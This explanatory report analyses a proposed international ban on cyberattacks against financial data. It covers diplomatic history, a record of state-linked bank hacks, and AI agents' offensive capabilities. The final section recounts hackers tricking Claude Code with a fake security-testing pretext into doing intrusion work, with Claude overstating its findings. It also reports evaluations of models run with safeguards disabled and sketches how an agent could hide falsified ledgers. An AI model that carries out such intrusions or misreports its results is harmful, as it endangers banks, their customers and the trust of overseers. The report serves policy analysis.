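The proposed ban extends to wartime because the existing laws of war might not protect financial data. The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, an influential study of how those laws apply to cyber operations, concluded that data are not an "object". On that view, the ban on attacking civilian objects doesn't cover a bank's records. The United States also counts some "war-sustaining" activities as legitimate targets, which could include banks. The proposal predicts that most attacks will come in the grey area between peace and war, so a rule for peacetime alone would invite arguments about when peace had ended. It also cites the need for money that still works after a war.

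Their historical example only partly supports this. In 1914 Britain used its dominance of world trade and finance against Germany, but abandoned the strategy within three months because its own businesses, workers and allies protested. This shows how quickly economic warfare can hurt the country that starts it, but Britain still tried it in an already highly integrated economy.

American commanders might ask why they may bomb a bank's vault but not alter its ledger. In a shorter article, Maurer and colleagues suggested that Washington could keep its targeting doctrine and still treat bombing and data manipulation differently, since damage to data may spread beyond the bank, unlike damage to a building. They left the question open for negotiators.

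### Why the G20 never adopted it

Maurer and colleagues consulted officials and financial institutions in countries including the United States, Russia and China about the proposal, and called the response generally positive. In an April brief, they asked the G20 to include the proposed wording in its leaders' July statement and to set up a working group. When the leaders met in Hamburg, they acknowledged the danger to financial stability and said they would wait for the Financial Stability Board's review, according to iTnews' *G20 leaders fret over 'malicious' bank attacks*.

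No G20 government is known to have explained publicly why the ban went no further, but there is some indirect evidence. One problem was that finance ministries don't command military hackers. Maurer and Nelson's *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats* reported in 2020 that the officials responsible for banks, diplomacy and national security had little to do with each other. When the Financial Stability Board published a glossary of cyber terms in 2018, it left out "cyber attack" because the term sounded like national security and lay outside its mandate. The G7 created one group of cyber experts for finance and another for diplomatic norms in 2016, but the two had not met by 2020.

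The timing was also bad, because a new round of the UN expert group had collapsed in June 2017, shortly before the Hamburg summit, in a dispute over how international law applies to cyber operations. American politicians and the financial industry tried again in November 2018. Maurer and Nelson reproduce letters asking Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to seek a G20 statement against attacks on financial institutions. Two years later, Maurer and Nelson were still urging the G20 to act.

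These obstacles don't fully explain the failure, because the G20's leaders had adopted a cyber norm before. In November 2015 they endorsed the ban on commercial spying, two months after Obama and Xi agreed on it. Two rival powers never jointly backed the financial proposal, which was probably the decisive difference. Military planners may also have disliked giving up an option in wartime, though there is no public record that they objected.

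### Finance in the UN's later reports

Meanwhile, the UN revived its talks and opened them to every member state. An early draft from the new working group singled out the health and financial sectors, and Singapore asked for special protection for systems that serve many countries at once. The group's final report of March 2021 listed financial services among the services that states may regard as critical infrastructure. A smaller expert group included them in a similar list that May. Neither report set a separate rule for finance, and both left each government to decide what counts as critical.

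In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed the 11 norms by consensus. In the paragraph on threats to critical infrastructure, they expressed concern about attacks on "specific sectors" without naming any. They also recognised that some infrastructure serves several countries and that an attack on it could have global effects, which describes a large payment system well.

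A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the working group. It has plenary sessions and two specialist groups that will meet for five days a year, according to MP-IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* recounts that the European Union and several developing countries wanted AI threats to be a priority, but the United States and Israel opposed going into detail. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker from the German Council on Foreign Relations tells delegates there is a "huge gap" in carrying out the norms on critical infrastructure.

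By 2020, Maurer and Nelson had found three governments that had gone further on their own and said publicly how international law applies to attacks on finance. Britain and Australia said that interfering with the stability of another state's financial system would break the ban on intervening in that state's affairs. The Netherlands wouldn't rule out treating a very serious financial attack as a use of force. Such statements slightly strengthen 13(f), because the norm forbids only what international law already forbids.

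### Biden's 16 sectors

In May 2021 criminals believed to operate from Russia locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then stopped delivering fuel to much of the American east coast. President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. The White House didn't publish the list, but the number matches the 16 sectors that the American government designates as critical, which include financial services.

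The official sectors are broad. "Commercial facilities" include casinos, campgrounds and film studios, as Just Security pointed out in an earlier article on the UN norm. Such a broad list makes it hard to tell which attacks would bring a serious response, and Biden said only that the United States would respond in kind if Russia broke these basic norms. Putin agreed to expert talks but never publicly accepted the list, so it was more an American demand than a Russian pledge.

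Within three weeks, a Russian-speaking gang called REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and through it as many as 1,500 businesses. In September another gang, BlackMatter, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. BlackMatter had said publicly that it avoided critical infrastructure. When the cooperative protested that it was part of the food supply, the gang replied that it was too small to count as critical infrastructure.

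Russia eventually acted in January 2022, when its security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at Washington's request. American officials said one of them was behind the Colonial attack. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. Putin may have made the arrests to gain goodwill while his army gathered at the border, in which case the list had little to do with them. In January 2024 a water tank in the small town of Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed after hackers tampered with its controls. Mandiant, a security company, linked the group that claimed responsibility to the Russian military unit that had attacked Ukraine's grid.

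### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had broken into infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group had little interest in the information that spies usually want, and the agencies concluded that it was pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access now to disrupt systems later, perhaps during a war over Taiwan.

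China denied responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Its foreign ministry called the first accusations a disinformation campaign, and a government agency later claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials came closer to an admission at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, and the American delegation took them as a warning.

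None of this probably broke norm 13(f), because nothing stopped working. The Carnegie draft tried to address this problem in finance by treating hidden destructive code as a breach. But Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, so there was little hidden code. An intruder that did the same inside a bank might not break the Carnegie rule until it changed an account balance.

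The United States has weak grounds to object to pre-positioning itself. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American forces had placed potentially disruptive code inside Russia's electricity grid, though President Trump denied the report. Both governments may well regard this access as a deterrent, and neither is likely to give it up because of a voluntary norm.

The American agencies did not include financial services in their list of sectors. This may be because China sees more risk to itself in disrupting American banks than American waterworks. It could also be that banks keep intruders out better than small utilities do, or that nobody has found the intruders yet.

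### What the promises had behind them

| Rule | What it covered | Penalty in view | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm 13(f), 2015 | Any infrastructure that a state calls critical | None agreed | Attack on Ukraine's grid within six months |
| Obama–Xi pledge, 2015 | Theft of business secrets for commercial gain | Sanctions on Chinese companies | Fewer known intrusions, then accusations of breach |
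| Carnegie draft, 2017 | Integrity of financial data | None specified | Never adopted |
| Biden's list, 2021 | 16 broad sectors | An unspecified cyber response | Some arrests, then war in Ukraine |

The Obama–Xi pledge had a narrow scope, a threatened penalty that Beijing took seriously and a Chinese leader with his own reasons to comply. With only one partial success to study, nobody can be certain which of these mattered most. The evidence is strongest for the penalty, because the decline in Chinese hacking began soon after the first criminal charges and Xi negotiated when sanctions were close. The narrow scope probably made agreement possible, because it let both countries keep spying for national security.

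The end of the pledge supports the same explanation, though less clearly. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by complying. In 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft and partly over much wider complaints about Chinese trade policy. Stopping the hacking would no longer have spared China the tariffs. But American officials had already seen China's behaviour getting worse, so the tariffs can't be the only reason the pledge failed.

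A ban on corrupting financial data would be about as narrow as the 2015 pledge, and China has a motive to comply because it has an interest in keeping dollar payments working. But nobody has yet attached a penalty to such a ban. The response to the Ukrainian blackout suggests that the united front Maurer and colleagues hoped for could take years to form. Western governments could still threaten to cut large Chinese banks off from the dollar. They have already cut off much of Russia's banking system, so they have less left to threaten Russia with.

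## Which attacks on banks and exchanges have already broken the norm?

No attack has broken a norm specific to finance, because states have never adopted one. But since at least 2007, governments and groups linked to them have flooded banks' websites with traffic, wiped their computers and stolen their money. A few of those operations apparently broke the UN's broader 2015 norm on critical infrastructure. No major power is publicly known to have shut down another's core payment system or falsified its ledgers.

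The table covers the main cyber operations. It measures attribution from the start of an attack to the first formal accusation by a government.

| Date | Target | Damage | Accused | Time to attribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2007 | Estonian banks, media and ministries | Availability | Russia | Days, without proof | Estonia fined one student |
| Late 2011 to mid-2013 | 46 victims, mainly US financial firms | Availability | Iran | More than four years | US charges against seven Iranians |
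| March 2013 | South Korean banks and broadcasters | Destruction | North Korea | Three weeks | No known penalty |
| February 2016 | Bangladesh's central bank | Theft, hidden by false records | North Korea | Two years and seven months | Charges and sanctions against a programmer |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian banks and many other firms (NotPetya) | Destruction | Russia | Four days for Ukraine, nearly eight months for the US and UK | Sanctions in 2018 and 2020, US charges in 2020 |
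| February 2022 | Ukrainian state banks and defence ministry | Availability | Russia | Three days | Russia's invasion the next week |
| February 2025 | Bybit exchange | Theft of $1.5 billion | North Korea | Five days | FBI request to block the coins |
| June 2025 | Bank Sepah and reportedly Bank Pasargad, Iran | Destruction | Unnamed foreigners | Iran named no state at the time | A rebuild from partial backups |
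| June 2025 | Nobitex exchange, Iran | Destruction of $90 million | Unnamed foreigners | Iran named no state at the time | Shorter opening hours for Iranian exchanges |
| June 2026 | Four Iranian state banks | Availability | Nobody officially | None known | A second attack ten days later |
| October 2026 | Binance exchange | Theft of $6.3 billion | North Korea | Two days | $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned within a month |

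### Flooded websites

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Russian hackers responded with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until users can't reach it. The heaviest wave began on 9 May and concentrated on banks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Review of Past Cyber Incidents Involving Financial Institutions* reports that two large banks suspended online banking and that customers couldn't use Estonian debit cards abroad. The hackers had shared instructions openly in Russian chatrooms. Estonia accused the Russian government of ordering the attacks but couldn't prove it, and Russia refused to help with the investigation. An Estonian court fined one student about $1,600.

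The campaign against American banks lasted much longer. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, attackers flooded the websites of 46 victims over 176 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Iranians Working for Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps-Affiliated Entities Charged* (2016). Hundreds of thousands of customers couldn't reach their accounts online, and the victims spent tens of millions of dollars defending themselves, but the attackers took no customer data. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, but American officials privately told reporters they suspected Iran.

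The government formally made that accusation only in March 2016, when it charged seven Iranians whose employers worked for the Revolutionary Guards. Attorney General Lynch said the United States would not allow any nation to "sabotage American financial institutions" (*Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*). Her statement set out a clear limit, but it came nearly three years after the attacks had ended. Washington may have waited partly because it was negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran for much of that time.

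Attribution was far quicker in February 2022, when Russian troops were massed on Ukraine's border. On the 15th, floods of traffic disrupted the defence ministry's web portal and services at several large state-owned banks. Three days later the American and British governments blamed Russia, as The Moscow Times' *U.S., Britain, Say Russia’s GRU Behind Cyberattacks on Ukraine* (2022) reported. The Australian Government did the same in *Attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activity against Ukraine* (2022). Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said Russia counts on attribution taking a long time, according to ITPro's *UK, US officials say Russia was behind DDoS attacks against Ukraine*. Russia denied involvement. It invaded the following week, and any response to the attack on the banks became part of the response to the invasion.

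### Wiped computers in Seoul and Kyiv

North Korea has apparently destroyed South Korean bank data more than once. In April 2011, an attack on Nonghyup, an agricultural cooperative with a large bank, erased some credit-card customers' records and disrupted its services for three days. On 20 March 2013, malware deleted files at Nonghyup and two other banks, Shinhan and Jeju, and disrupted cash machines and mobile payments. Some branches could not operate for two hours.

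South Korean officials first said that the 2013 malware had come from an internet address in China. They withdrew this a day later because the address belonged to Nonghyup's internal network. In April they blamed North Korea. Fortunately, nobody acted on the false lead, which pointed at a much larger country than North Korea.

NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, did far more damage. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it was built to destroy them. It interrupted banking, electricity, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to the Australian Government, and then spread to companies around the world. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. When the United States and Britain did the same in February 2018, the White House promised "international consequences" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). American sanctions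 followed a month later. The European sanctions and American charges of 2020 over the attack on Ukraine's electricity grid also covered NotPetya.

NotPetya weakens the argument that self-interest protects banks. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* notes that the malware also affected Russian businesses. Russia's hackers must have either failed to foresee this or accepted it. American officials held back from attacking Iraq's banks in 2003 because they feared the damage would spread abroad, but that fear won't restrain a government that doesn't consider such damage or trusts its hackers to contain it.

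### North Korea's thefts

In February 2016 hackers used the Bangladesh central bank's own Swift credentials to send 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Four went through, sending $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. Another failed because somebody had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name. The hackers had timed the theft so that weekends in Dhaka and New York would keep the two banks from sorting it out. They had also installed software in Dhaka that deleted records of the transfers, altered reported balances and stopped a printer from producing its usual log.

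In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the thieves as cybercriminals. It found no public evidence that a state had manipulated a financial institution's data, and took this as a sign that states were holding back. But in September 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft, in a complaint listed in *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, published by the US cyber defence agency, CISA. If the prosecutors are right, a state had falsified a central bank's records a year before Carnegie proposed its ban. The hackers did it to hide a theft rather than to destroy trust in the bank, but the proposed ban makes no exception for that motive, so it would have covered the false balances.

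North Korean hackers have since taken much larger sums from cryptocurrency exchanges. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit. They altered the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw a routine transaction on the screen but signed a different one. The FBI accused North Korea five days after the theft, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

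On 29 October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, within minutes. Two days later the FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). Binance shut down for several days and replaced the coins from its reserves. Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean official and the leader's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026).

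The totals for North Korean theft come mostly from companies that sell tracing services. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them, Chainalysis, puts losses from suspected North Korean hacks at more than $13 billion since 2021. The Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that. Another tracing company, Elliptic, counted about 40,000 transactions in the first days of the laundering, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was probably done by ordinary automation with human oversight, not by an AI agent.

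By 23 November the American government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The thieves or their buyers still had about $3.4 billion, more than twice what Bybit lost. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, a later freeze mostly hurts the launderers, and would hurt North Korea only if the launderers offered a worse price next time.

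The diplomatic response was slower than the FBI's. A week after the theft, a South Korean official said Seoul hadn't begun discussing sanctions because the circumstances weren't fully established, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). The State Department urged all UN members to enforce existing sanctions. Maurer and colleagues had expected states to unite against an isolated violator, and North Korea should be the easiest case for that.

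### Bank Sepah loses its data

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. On 17 June a cyberattack disabled Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that handles the pay of Iran's military. The most detailed account comes from Hamidreza Amouzegar, a senior engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025), Amouzegar wrote that Sepah's main data centre had gone offline and that all its stored data seemed to be corrupted. Engineers tried to switch to the backup site and found the same damage there. According to the post, Bank Pasargad also lost its data.

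Dotin had built a data centre that fits in a suitcase, named Samsonite, which could briefly run card payments without the bank's main systems. Pasargad already had one and restored limited services early on 19 June. Sepah didn't, and could process basic card payments again only on 20 June, after its engineers had rebuilt the system from partial offline backups. Amouzegar dated Sepah's full recovery to 27 June. According to the post, a bank that handles more than a billion transactions a month loses over 30 million of them if it loses one day's records.

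This account comes from one person, whose employer made the rescue equipment. It also doesn't quite fit the rest of the article, which said on 19 July that cash machines and online banking at both banks had been mostly out of action until recently. The outage at Sepah is well supported. Iranian officials acknowledged "technical disruptions", and a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had erased the bank's data. The group's reported claim did not mention Pasargad, so the evidence for data loss there is weaker.

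A day after the attack on Sepah, Predatory Sparrow took more than $90 million in bitcoin and other coins from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. SecurityWeek's *Predatory Sparrow Burns $90 Million on Iranian Crypto Exchange* explains that the group sent the coins to addresses whose names insulted the Revolutionary Guards and for which nobody has the key, so no one, including the hackers, can spend them. Chainalysis supplied the figure, but anyone can check the transfers on public blockchains, so the loss at Nobitex is better documented than the damage inside Sepah.

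Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a group of activists, but researchers have long linked it to Israel. Iranian officials blamed foreign "sabotage cells" without naming Israel, even though the two countries were openly at war. Iran also had little means of retaliating with similar attacks. Khorrami (2025), in *Digital frontlines*, judged that Iran's cyberattacks during the war were modest and did not change the course of the war.

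If Amouzegar's account is right, the attack on Sepah closely resembled the ledger attack that the Carnegie draft was meant to prevent. But the hackers destroyed data instead of falsifying it, so Sepah's engineers knew at once that they needed an older copy.

### A missile, a threat and a drone

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 11 March a missile destroyed Sepah's digital security centre in Tehran, as American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* (2026) reported. Iranian state television said several employees had died. Iran International, an outlet opposed to the Iranian government, said the bank had been processing soldiers' salaries at the time. Online banking was down at Sepah and Bank Melli, though it isn't clear that the missile caused both outages. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran wages economic war in hopes of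 outlasting U.S. and Israel* (2026) attributed the strike to "the U.S. or Israel".

Lawyers disagree about whether a bank that pays an army is a lawful target, but a spokesperson for Iran's military command, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, called the strike "illegitimate and uncommon". He said it forced Iran to target banks in the Middle East linked to the United States and Israel, and told people to stay at least a kilometre away from banks. The threat covered a whole category of banks and went well beyond cyberattacks.

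Two days later a drone attack slightly damaged one building in Dubai's international financial centre, where Goldman Sachs and other foreign banks have offices. Citibank and Standard Chartered were among the banks that told staff to work remotely that month. The damage is confirmed, but there is no public evidence that the drone was aimed at a bank.

The online retaliation is harder to assess. One pro-Iranian group said it had attacked the websites of Riyadh Bank and the Bank of Jordan, and another said it had broken into Israeli payment infrastructure. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted about 60 active hacking groups in early March. It expected their attacks to be of low to medium significance and warned that such groups often exaggerate. Iran's internet traffic had also fallen to between 1 and 4 percent of normal, which probably hampered the state's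 own hackers.

Zolfaghari's statement is the closest example in this record of a government invoking a rule that protects banks. He treated the strike as a breach that justified Iran's response. By the reasoning in Nicaragua v. United States, that tends to confirm the rule. But banks in Dubai and Bahrain became less safe as a result. States that enforce a rule by breaking it in return may weaken its protection faster than they restore it.

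### Four state banks go offline

On Saturday 13 June 2026, in the fourth month of the war, card payments stopped working in supermarkets, restaurants and petrol stations in Tehran. Some shops wrote down purchases to settle later, according to the Oman Observer's *Cyberattack disrupts banking services in Iran* (2026). Iran's Banking Coordination Council confirmed a cyberattack. The attackers targeted communications infrastructure shared by four state-owned banks: Melli, Tejarat, Saderat and the Export Development Bank. Officials said that customers' data were safe and that the problem was already solved, but NIAC's *Iran’s Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure* (2026), an analysis by an Iranian-American advocacy group, says the recovery reportedly took several days.

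A second attack on 23 June disrupted card services at Melli, Saderat and Tejarat. The state-owned company that runs Iran's card network caused part of the outage itself by suspending some of the network to keep intruders away from customers' money. Customers of at least six other banks reported trouble in the following days. Some initially unaffected banks also had outages because so many people turned to them at once, a small real-world example of the kind of spread that the New York Fed economists simulated.

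A group called Black Wolves, which news reports describe as Iranian, claimed the first attack. An Iranian member of parliament said that nobody had yet established where the attacks came from. The outages would look the same whether Black Wolves are Iranian dissidents acting alone or a proxy for Israel or the United States. In the first case no state broke any promise, but in the second a government disrupted a country's everyday payments, which the UN norm forbids unless the laws of war allow it.

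### A breach, a crime or an act of war?

The UN norm dates from June 2015, so the earlier attacks on Estonian, American and South Korean banks couldn't have broken it. NotPetya and the 2022 attack on Ukrainian banks probably broke it. Russia had helped write the norm, the victims provided services to the public, and several governments accused Russia by name. The norm covers operations that stop infrastructure from serving people as well as those that damage it, so the 2022 attack could count even if slow websites aren't "damage".

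American officials have mostly treated North Korea's thefts as crimes that pay for weapons. The State Department's comments on Binance were about cutting off the regime's illicit revenue and enforcing sanctions, though one Justice Department official did mention "safeguarding the integrity of our financial system". Theft is illegal almost everywhere, so prosecutors can condemn it without a norm between states, and their condemnation is poor evidence that one exists. The false balance reports in Bangladesh would be a better test of the norm, but governments have said much more about the stolen $81 million than about the records.

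A government may stay silent about an attack because it sees nothing wrong with it, or for other reasons. The United States said nothing officially about Iran's campaign for years, then called it an attack on America's economic well-being. Iran's officials may have avoided naming Israel in 2025 because they didn't want to admit how deeply the hackers had got into Bank Sepah. Other victims lack proof, fear a run on the bank or want to avoid pressure to retaliate.

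### How well does the pattern hold?

Attacks on finance seem to happen mostly in wars, around states cut off from the world economy, or for theft, while major powers leave each other's core payment systems alone. Nearly every row of the table fits this pattern, but that is weak evidence for it, because almost any attack would fit in at least one of the three ways. The counterexample to look for is a damaging peacetime attack by a country with close ties to world finance, for some purpose other than money.

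The attack on Estonia comes closest to breaking the norm, if the Russian government was behind it, but it caused only days of trouble with online banking and bank cards. The intrusion at the American stock exchange Nasdaq, which the FBI detected in October 2010, could have been more serious. The malware resembled tools made by Russia's security service, and American intelligence agencies thought at first that it might be able to wipe the exchange's systems. Investigators eventually concluded that the hackers mainly wanted to copy Nasdaq's technology. Nobody used the malware to disrupt trading, so the intrusion remains only a possible case of pre-positioning.

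Sanctions give Iran fewer reasons to spare Western banks, and they also seem to give other countries fewer reasons to spare Iranian ones. American sanctions had kept Iranians from using the dollar for years before 2025, so hackers could destroy Sepah's data with little risk that a bank in Tel Aviv or New York would go unpaid. This fits the self-interest argument better than it fits a norm, which ought to protect a bank regardless of who trades with it.

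The claim about major powers has held in its hardest test so far. When Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, Russia had a strong motive to attack Western payment systems, and its hackers had experience attacking Ukrainian banks. In June 2023, pro-Russian groups threatened to bring down European banking. The European Investment Bank's website was disrupted, but payments continued. Russia may have been deterred by NATO, unable to do more, or hoping to recover its reserves. No public evidence suggests that a norm against attacking banks restrained it.

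Criminals have come closer to the core of the financial system than rival governments have. In November 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit, seeking a ransom, disabled systems at the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of trades in American government bonds. As far as anyone knows, neither the American nor the Chinese government had attacked this link between ICBC and the bond market.

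### Attacks that left no trace

This section relies on attacks that became public. A timeline from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists about 200 incidents from 2007 to 2022, but it isn't meant to be complete. Some of those incidents became public only by luck. For example, people know about a six-month intrusion at the investment bank Morgan Stanley in 2009 because somebody leaked emails about it.

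The counts also depend on who compiles them. Insurance Journal (2019) described a study by Carnegie and BAE Systems, a British defence company, which found that states were believed to be behind 23 of 94 attacks reported as financial crimes since 2007. Most of the 23 came from countries like Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. The number rose from two in 2017 to six in 2018, but better detection or a greater willingness to accuse governments could explain the increase. Western operations may be missing because Western companies are less likely to look for them or publish what they find. In 2012, the Russian firm Kaspersky found one possible example, Gauss, which stole data from customers of Lebanese banks. Kaspersky linked this malware to the makers of Stuxnet, widely believed to be the United States and Israel. Part of Gauss was encrypted, and researchers never worked out what that part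 did.

Failed attacks are harder still to count. In December 2016 Russia's security service announced that foreign spies were about to attack several major Russian banks and spread rumours of bankruptcies. On the day it had named, weak floods of traffic reached five large financial institutions. The company that owned the suspect servers said it had found nothing malicious, and no evidence of the rumour campaign ever appeared. The Russians may have prevented a serious attempt to start a bank run or exaggerated a minor nuisance.

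The record is least reliable on falsified data, which is where a financial norm would matter most. Carnegie's inference that states were holding back has some support, because the technique was available. Between 2013 and 2015, the criminal gang behind the Carbanak malware got into banks' accounting systems and inflated balances. It could raise a $1,000 balance to $10,000 and transfer out $9,000, and the customer would still see the right amount. States could surely have done the same. But the gang had to take money out of the banks to profit, and the missing money helped to expose it. A state that changed a few balances to test its access, and then changed them back, would leave no missing money for anyone to notice.

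## What can autonomous AI agents do to a bank or payment system now?

AI agents can now take over a well-secured company network by themselves, at least in a test where nobody tries to stop them. It is less clear whether they could falsify a bank's ledger and keep the change hidden, because the main tests didn't measure that. Public accounts of the major attacks on banks and exchanges since 2007 describe none that an agent carried out from start to finish without human direction. The closest real case is the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, whose targets included financial institutions.

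### Thirty targets and a few minutes of human work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers divided the work. A person chose each target, then the hackers' software split the attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told the model they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

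The agents looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People's main role was to approve the break-in, the use of the passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic put the agents' share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent, but their share of the whole operation may have been lower, because the company could see only what happened on its own service.

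The hackers got into only a handful of roughly 30 targets, and the successes that Anthropic describes were at technology companies and government agencies, not banks. Claude also overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that was more than a year ago, and later models are far more capable.

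No fully autonomous attack is on record, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. A bank that investigates a break-in may learn which commands the intruder ran but not whether a person or a model chose them.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

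The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten the network in every completed run.

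*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run, the five-hour one in the headline, cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models also formed and tested theories about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

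The test still favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. An ordinary customer would get different results, but a government that built or stole a similar model could switch off the safeguards too. The costs cover only the use of the model, so a real attacker would pay more.

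OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating for both models. OpenAI defines "Critical" partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

A test on real software and hardware had less one-sided results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on challenges labelled Easy, 30 percent on Medium and 39 percent on Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. But neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which suggests that the best-protected targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra,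 even though it had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run.

### How much a company network resembles a bank

In AISI's tests, the models had to take control of a network. An intruder who controls a bank's network still has to use it to carry out an attack, and some attacks need much more knowledge of banking than others.

| Aim inside the bank | Closest evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
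| Copy data | The 2025 campaign, in which agents extracted and sorted a technology company's data | Whether the bank's security staff would notice |
| Stop payments | Takeovers of Zero Energy | Whether defenders would step in or a backup site would take over |
| Falsify balances for weeks | No direct test | Whether the false entries would survive routine checks |

The last aim is hard because banks constantly compare records. If an agent adds $5 million to Bank A's balance at the clearing bank, that night's checks will show that the day's payments don't explain the increase. The agent could invent a matching payment from Bank B. The clearing bank's books would then balance, but Bank A and Bank B would each find a payment in their statements that their own systems had never recorded. To keep the fraud hidden, the attacker would have to know who checks which records and when, and might have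 to break into several banks.

Human thieves have had to learn this too. The Carbanak gang recorded bank employees' screens to study their routines before it inflated any balances.

An agent could learn a bank's routines faster than a person because it can read thousands of manuals and emails in an afternoon. But it would have trouble checking its own work. It can test a stolen password immediately, but it can't find out whether a false entry survives the overnight checks until they run, and by then a mistake may have exposed it. Stopping payments takes less knowledge and less waiting. So for now, agents probably increase the danger of outages more than the danger of hidden falsification, and the Carnegie draft did not cover outages.

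Core payment systems are also better defended than most companies. Their operators watch them around the clock, keep backup sites and restrict who can connect. An attacker can avoid some of those defences by attacking a smaller bank or a supplier instead. In the New York Fed simulations, the failure of one shared supplier left much of the banking system short of cash.

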